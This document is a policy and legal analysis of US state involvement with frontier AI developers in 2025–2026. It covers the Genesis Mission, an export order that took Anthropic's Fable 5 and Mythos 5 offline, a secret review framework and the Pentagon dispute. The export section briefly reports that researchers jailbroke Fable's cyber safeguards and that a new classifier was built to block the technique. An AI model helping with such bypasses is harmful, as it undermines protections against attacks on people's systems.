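5. **Agreements with rivals.** China would not join, because the risk of espionage would be too high. But the partnership could share edited test results with it and accept inspections, to show that there were no secret training runs.

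In the fourth phase, a developer that stayed out of the partnership would always train on older chips. If this cost the invented developer a fifth of its $50 billion turnover, it would lose $10 billion a year. It would rather join, even if the partnership imposed a delay costing $1 billion on each new model. The threat to withhold newer chips is plausible because companies in allied countries dominate most of the steps between designing a chip and installing it in a data centre. Governments would still need legal authority to tell chipmakers whom to supply. The US Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first, but chipmakers and their other customers would probably challenge an attempt to reserve a whole generation of chips.

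### Advantages and drawbacks

Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. He judges that the allied project would be the most legitimate, the safest, the least likely to cause a race or a war, and the hardest to misuse, but that an American project would be better protected against theft. He ranks the allied project last on feasibility and private projects first, because private projects already exist.

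The partners would share the cost, and allies could contribute chips, researchers and cheap electricity. A project with a clear lead would have more time for testing. A US president would find it harder to use the technology for a surprise attack if several other governments had to know about the preparations.

However, joint decisions could end in deadlock, and every extra participant gives spies another opportunity. Strict security would mean intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms and limits on foreign travel, which would put off recruits and slow research. Belfield also expects more bureaucracy and less variety in how developers train models.

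Belfield thinks Washington would make the final decisions and consult allies and companies without giving them a vote, which weakens the claim that allies would restrain the United States. The allies' main power would be to leave, a serious threat while the project still needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get started. But the computers would be in the United States, and an ally that left after the fourth phase could lose access to the best models. Allies would therefore do well to negotiate any veto before they sign.

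### Contract terms that give a state a say

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, with Lockheed Martin as lead contractor. Allied governments joined at one of three tiers, depending on how much they paid. The tier affected how much technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how soon they got access. These terms gave allies a share of the benefits, but the United States kept first access to the most advanced capabilities. The programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

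The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) is a better example of a state gaining influence over a company it didn't own. Congress created it in 1962 to develop commercial satellite communications. Private investors owned it, and telephone companies could hold up to half of the shares. The president appointed three of the 15 directors. These three could see the company's plans and object to them, but the other 12 could easily outvote them.

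The government's stronger powers over COMSAT came from the founding law. The company needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval to borrow money or to issue more stock after its first share sale. The commission also had to ensure that suppliers could compete for the company's contracts. So the government could influence COMSAT's growth without a majority on its board.

An AI partnership could copy this fairly easily. In Belfield's third phase, governments decide whether to pay for each new cluster, and they could refuse until the previous model passes its safety tests. Threatening to refuse would be more credible than threatening to close the whole project, because governments would only have to withhold money they had not yet spent.

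### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the closest thing the United States has to a joint project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission applies AI to science and leaves companies to develop general-purpose frontier models. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

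The government contributes scientific data, supercomputers, its 17 national laboratories and research funding. The order requires the department to combine these in a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and AI agents can plan and run experiments. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several federal agencies were contributing.

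On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The memoranda seem to have committed them to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information that leaves specific projects to later agreements. Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" access to Claude and a team of engineers. At least one smaller company, Radical AI, negotiated its own wording, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*.

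Larger promises came later, through a consortium the department set up in February 2026. By July its members had committed more than $800 million in computing, model access, expertise and direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

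The order contains no terms on testing or releasing the companies' own models, and the Department of Energy's announcements mention none. The order does direct the department to set rules on intellectual property, cyber security and the vetting of outside collaborators. For funded projects, the department's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* has sections on research security, reporting and approvals, and termination. The department could presumably end a project that broke its terms, but this would stop the research, not the launch of a model.

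The mission may give companies more leverage over the department than it gives the department over them. The October commitments are worth about eight times the $293 million the department offered research teams in its main funding call. Large teams had to include a company to apply, and Wilkinson found that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards. If the department fell out with a major supplier, many of its projects could suffer. The companies would lose goodwill and feedback from expert users, which are valuable but easier to do without. Computing credits also cost a company less than their face value if it has spare capacity.

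### Control by many small steps

Genesis is one of several ways in which the US government has become more involved with AI developers. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke predicted this kind of gradual involvement. They argued that American companies would build the most capable AI, that it would affect national security, and that the government would want control over those effects. They thought it could gain that control by combining measures such as reporting duties, limits on customers, security rules and shareholdings, and would take full ownership "only as a last resort".

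They gave several reasons against outright nationalisation. The companies that own or finance the leading developers were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI teams were closely tied to the rest of the business. American politicians also tend to believe that private competition produces better technology. Belfield reached a similar conclusion, adding that the government had little recent experience of running anything so large.

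The table compares their main expectations, including some measures that they listed only as possibilities, with events up to early December 2026.

| Expectation | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closer oversight of developers | Five developers had agreed to government testing, but voluntarily | Partly right |
| Limits on customers or release | The government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June | Right |
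| Joint projects | Genesis and classified work | Right |
| State shareholdings | The government bought into the chipmaker Intel, but stakes in AI developers were still only an idea | Partly right |
| No deliberate slowing of American AI | The White House encouraged faster development | Right |
| No outright nationalisation | The developers remained private | Right so far |

This is a good record, but it was fairly easy to achieve, because Cheng and Katzke described so many possible measures that almost any new policy would have matched one. Their more precise claim, that control would increase progressively, was only partly right. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. After its repeal, the government went back to relying on voluntary agreements, until Mythos alarmed officials in 2026. Control has so far increased in jumps, after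 frightening events. The Cairo Review, which judged in June that soft nationalisation was already under way, likewise expects it to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

Trump has shown interest in part-ownership. In June 2026 he told reporters that making Americans partners in the AI revolution would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A small stake would still be consistent with the forecast.

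The prediction about full nationalisation is the least certain. Cost, ideology and lawsuits are strong obstacles in normal times, but a government might go ahead despite all three if it believed a company was about to lose control of a dangerous system. It could also seize one laboratory without buying all of Google. The Cairo Review names possible triggers, including a Chinese breakthrough and a major training run that officials discovered too late. It notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization".

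### Can a partner also regulate?

A government that has staked its reputation on a project may overlook the project's faults. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and critics complained for years that it put promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body.

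That department now has a similar conflict over AI, on a smaller scale. Its National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, while the department relies on Anthropic and other developers to supply Genesis. Five of the agency's plants and sites belong to the consortium. No public evidence suggests that this has made any test less rigorous, but an official who reported a serious danger would create trouble for one of the department's partners.

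The main reply is that partners learn things that regulators don't. OpenAI has installed its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where government scientists can see how the models fail. Belfield adds that a joint project with no close rivals would have less reason to rush. Both points are reasonable, but the information helps only if it reaches someone willing and able to act on it.

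COMSAT is one model for this. NASA launched its satellites for a fee, while the Federal Communications Commission regulated the company. For AI, the Department of Energy could build systems and a separate agency could decide whether they were safe enough for further funding. Belfield would go further and have an international agency oversee the partnership. The Institute for Law & AI also sees the Genesis order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be used for harm. But separate agencies are not enough if both answer to the same president, who may want the project to succeed more than either agency does.

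### Concentrated power

A joint project could also weaken the checks that companies and governments now place on each other. Officials can investigate a company that abuses its models, and a company can refuse to help officials abuse them. Anthropic, for example, refused some uses in its dispute with the Pentagon. If a state-led partnership trained all the best models, there might be no outside developer left to refuse. Belfield acknowledges that a government could use advanced AI to undermine democracy.

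His first reply is that rising costs have already concentrated power in a few companies. This is true, but going from four leading projects to one is still a large change. With four companies, customers can switch suppliers, and an engineer who objects to one company's conduct can work for another.

Belfield's second reply is that a partnership would be much more open than the Manhattan Project, which officials hid from Congress and even the vice president. Several parliaments would debate the spending, and he also wants oversight by Congress and the courts and strong protection for whistleblowers. Parliamentary debate would make the project hard to hide, but it would do less to reveal how the government used the models, because the secrecy that protected the weights from spies would also hide misuse from the public.

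Belfield describes a possible technical safeguard, chips that would begin a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic key. Allies would then have a veto that didn't depend on threatening to leave. But the chips would take years to develop, and the veto would not cover what the United States did with a model after training.

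## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their launch. No federal law gave the government power over the release of AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls. The department had applied export controls to AI chips before, but never to the use of a hosted model, which stays on its developer's computers while customers use it over the internet. The controls lasted 18 days.

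### A voluntary order

Officials had worried about AI-assisted hacking since April, when Anthropic first shared Mythos with a limited group of organisations (Fortune, 2026). The administration argued for weeks over how strict a testing programme should be. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

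Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order directed security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the trusted partners who would get the model next.

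Some later accounts, including R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, describe the order as barring mandatory licences. The text in the Federal Register only rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, and another clause leaves departments' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its powers over exports, and did so ten days later.

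### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber security requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cyber security. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Anthropic gave government officials a preview before the launch and worked with them to reduce the risks.

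Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

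At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

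American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

### How export law might reach a hosted model

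Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This kind of notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

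Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opened a file of controlled weights, this could count as an export to Canada.

It is much less clear that a customer who types a question into a model receives an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control.

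| What counts as the export | Who would lose access | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, if the answers are needed to develop or use items that the rules already control |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Poorly, because the rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

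Lutnick's letter depended on the broadest of these theories. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the department's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. The letter also covered all foreigners, whereas the regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries.

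The government's best reply would probably be that foreigners could use their access for distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If distillation can copy much of what a model does, giving foreigners access is a little like handing over the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version people write and read, is a deemed export, but giving them the version computers run is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A court might still decide that distillation recovers more of a model's value than reconstruction does of a program's, but distillation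 has little to do with the jailbreak that prompted the letter.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the department's legal authority, and that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from control. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company called the harm to its business "existential". A week later the government lifted the controls, which ended most of what Legion wanted the court to stop.

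Legion's legal arguments look stronger than the government's, but they didn't guarantee a win. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned that courts defer heavily to the government on national security. It noted that a commentator had confidently predicted in March that a separate measure, the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, would fail in court, but the blacklisting was still in force in June.

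### Why Anthropic complied at once

Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours of the letter, though according to Sacks it had refused to do so when officials asked earlier. The company hadn't changed its mind about the risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the order a misunderstanding and said that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. The letter differed from the earlier request mainly in the penalty for refusing, since Anthropic might have been liable to prosecution if any foreigner used either model after 5:21 p.m.

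A lawsuit would not have solved this quickly, because the models would have had to stay offline unless a judge suspended the order. A frontier model has only a few months before a better one replaces it. Anthropic would also have been suing the department that issues the licences it needed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Few investors would want shares in a company whose best product the government might take offline again.

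Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, so rejecting the government's role altogether would have been awkward for the company. Amodei also wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and Anthropic objected to the letter mostly because those safeguards were absent. The company said it had so far received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

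### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides were soon talking daily. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it too. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

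The company's most concrete concession was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made four broader commitments:

- give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
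- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

American officials had already been testing Anthropic's models for nearly two years, including Fable before its launch, so the deal mainly added staff, computing power and time. Lutnick described it more broadly in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), writing that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He didn't elaborate, but "releases" could mean that officials expect a say in when the next model launches.

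The public may not have become much safer. Anthropic gave the task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including Anthropic's own small, older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could demonstrate how to exploit the software flaw. If this is right, an attacker blocked by the new classifier could use another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against it.

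### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, during which it sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials.

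OpenAI would not have done this otherwise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch, and its own safety policy didn't require the delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the most powerful version found flaws in two web browsers' code but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, and so fell short of the policy's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

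It is harder to show that the action against Anthropic caused OpenAI to agree. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, though showing officials a model is a much smaller concession than turning away customers. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected a longer delay if it refused.

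Punishing one company can change another's decision. Suppose the invented developer would lose $100 million by limiting a launch for two weeks, and $1 billion if the government forced the model off the market. If it sees a 5% chance of a ban, the expected cost of refusing is $50 million, so it refuses. After watching the government ban a rival's model, it raises its estimate to 30%. The expected cost of refusing is now $300 million, so it agrees to the limit, and the government doesn't have to send a second letter.

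### A blunt power, and hard to keep using

The order worked faster than any fine could have, but it was badly targeted. It took Fable away from Americans the letter didn't cover and from people who used it for work unrelated to cyber security. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Until 26 June, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, although some of them might have helped fix the problem.

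The government's own interests made a long ban unattractive. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that allied officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The first users to get Mythos 5 back included organisations that defend critical infrastructure. This fits the problem of time inconsistency, because the government could threaten to remove the model, but some of the users it most wanted to protect needed it.

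Competing models also reduced the benefit of continuing the ban. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout. By the time the ban ended, a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cyber security benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. Attackers could use these models instead, while Anthropic's customers still had to do without Fable. An export order would be even less useful against a model with published weights, because foreigners could already have copied them.

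Export law allows a less improvised approach. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify which technical features of a model worry it and publish a control that applies to every developer. Companies would then know in advance when they needed a licence. The department would still have to show that remote access counts as an export.

### Rules that smaller developers can't see

The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August but didn't publish it. Three days later it discussed the rules at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which accepted them.

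Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees might have only limited access to it. The limit on access could be important because it might restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its launch.

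Smaller developers complain that the largest companies can plan around rules that nobody else has read. For example, a start-up that hopes to launch in October can't tell its investors whether to expect a month's delay if it doesn't know whether the framework covers its model. The executive order lets developers ask the government whether a particular model is covered, which helps a little, but only once they have a model to ask about.

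The framework appears to exclude open models, so companies that publish their weights face fewer obstacles and might catch up with the leaders. But some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion also applies to the open Chinese models that worry Washington most.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of this secret. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities officials fear most. Those risks don't explain why officials would hide the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the way to challenge a decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for publication.

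In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the government gave the non-profit Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. They revealed hardly anything, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The White House later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

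### Licensing, security or retaliation?

Critics across the political spectrum say that the United States now has de facto licensing. Adam Conner argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government now influences what standards models must meet, who gets them first and when the public can use them. He sees the June order as an implicit threat to any company that resists. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, also describes an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

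The White House denies this. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received permission to release GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). That fairly describes the executive order, but de facto licensing doesn't require a legal mandate. OpenAI turned away customers until officials were satisfied, and Lutnick had reportedly told Altman he wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. The critics seem to be right about that launch, and the White House's September request about British testing suggests that the practice continued.

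Conner mainly fears that an administration could abuse secret rules. He argues that it could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or approve a favoured company's model while delaying a rival's. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but a company that suspected it would struggle to prove it without a published standard to compare its treatment with.

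De facto licensing could still be a response to a real danger. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case as an export lawyer would. A frontier model has civilian and military uses, so if officials think a jailbreak has exposed dangerous abilities to foreigners, it is cautious to stop access first and argue about the details later. Mythos 5's abilities were real. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

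Semafor reported that officials also thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This could explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards to bypass, and why Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. A brief pause to investigate both concerns seems defensible, and Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The evidence for keeping Fable offline for 18 days is weaker, given what Anthropic found other models could do. An order limited to dangerous cybersecurity answers would have matched the stated concern better.

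The third explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply-chain risk". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that events showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on models with comparable cyber abilities.

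However, the complaint began with Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no obvious wish to harm it. Officials asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. They also restricted OpenAI, which had much better relations with the Pentagon. That restriction was a request rather than an order, but Anthropic had already refused a request when it received its order. Hegseth's remark is evidence of hostility in the cabinet, though his department didn't issue the letter.

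Retaliation is possible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Hostility might have made officials quicker to use a drastic power even if their security concern was genuine. Just Security suggested in June that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining what threat it saw, what Anthropic had to do to address it, and whether other companies' models might have the same weakness.

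## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The dispute that led people to suspect retaliation in June began with two clauses in a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

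### The two excluded uses

Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible. For example, a model could build a detailed picture of someone's life from scattered records that officials may lawfully hold.

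Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government and from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

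Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men gave these orders on social media without citing a law (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026).

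OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*, OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the department's demands. Altman said OpenAI's agreement still reflected two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department already recognised both in law and policy. Anthropic wanted limits that sound very similar, but it wanted them to hold even if the law changed or officials interpreted it loosely, either of which would weaken a limit that relies on existing law.

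OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was criticizing a competitor that had just won the business. If OpenAI's layer could block a forbidden use, it would do something Anthropic's written limits could not.

### What the designation forbids

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The older one, section 3252, comes from the 2011 defence authorisation act. Congress was worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military computers, and the department described the threat in its own instructions as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The label normally applied to opponents such as China, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Canadian Lawyer. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security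 Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

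Section 3252 lets the department keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor. A firm building a command system for the army, for instance, could not put Claude in it. The firm could still use Claude in its payroll office, because the law doesn't cover equipment that is only incidental to the contract. Hegseth's post would have forbidden the payroll use as well. The department's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for this.

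The wider ban threatened Anthropic much more than losing the contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and remove 50–100% of what it earned from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

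These estimates come from Anthropic, which had a reason to make the harm look large. The department pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because a court had suspended the restrictions by then.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, mainly so that the military could get supplies quickly. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. The government can also use the act to collect information, and The Cairo Review notes that President Biden's 2023 order on safety-test results relied on it.

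The act would not have let Hegseth take over Anthropic or seize Claude's weights, because its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. It is less clear whether he could have used it to remove the two limits. Under the act's regulations, a supplier may reject an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude for these uses. The department could have replied that the limits were only contractual, so it was ordering the same model on different terms. That reply would have failed if the department had wanted Anthropic to train a new model for autonomous weapons.

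Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has decided the question. The threat still mattered in the litigation because it implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the other threat implied that it was a danger. A product can be both, but a department that really feared sabotage would have little reason to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

### Two courts, two answers

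On 9 March, Anthropic sued in the appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) and the district court in San Francisco. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 act can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. Section 3252 has no such route, so Anthropic took its other claims to the district court.

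Lin ruled first, on 26 March, and temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252 along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought that, during an active military conflict, keeping judges out of decisions about how the military obtained AI mattered more than one company's financial loss. The narrower exclusion therefore stayed in force, although the wider ban did not. In June the department reconsidered the designation and upheld it, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain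 risk designation, appeals court told*.

Lin's final ruling on 27 August went against the department on nearly every point. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The department had also ignored its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the department's records showed that it had considered milder measures.

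Lin also found that the department should have let Anthropic respond beforehand, because the company could have corrected a basic mistake. Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, but Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The department dropped this claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, although the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. Lin rejected only a few of Anthropic's claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

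A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. The majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a disagreement between the company and the department over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

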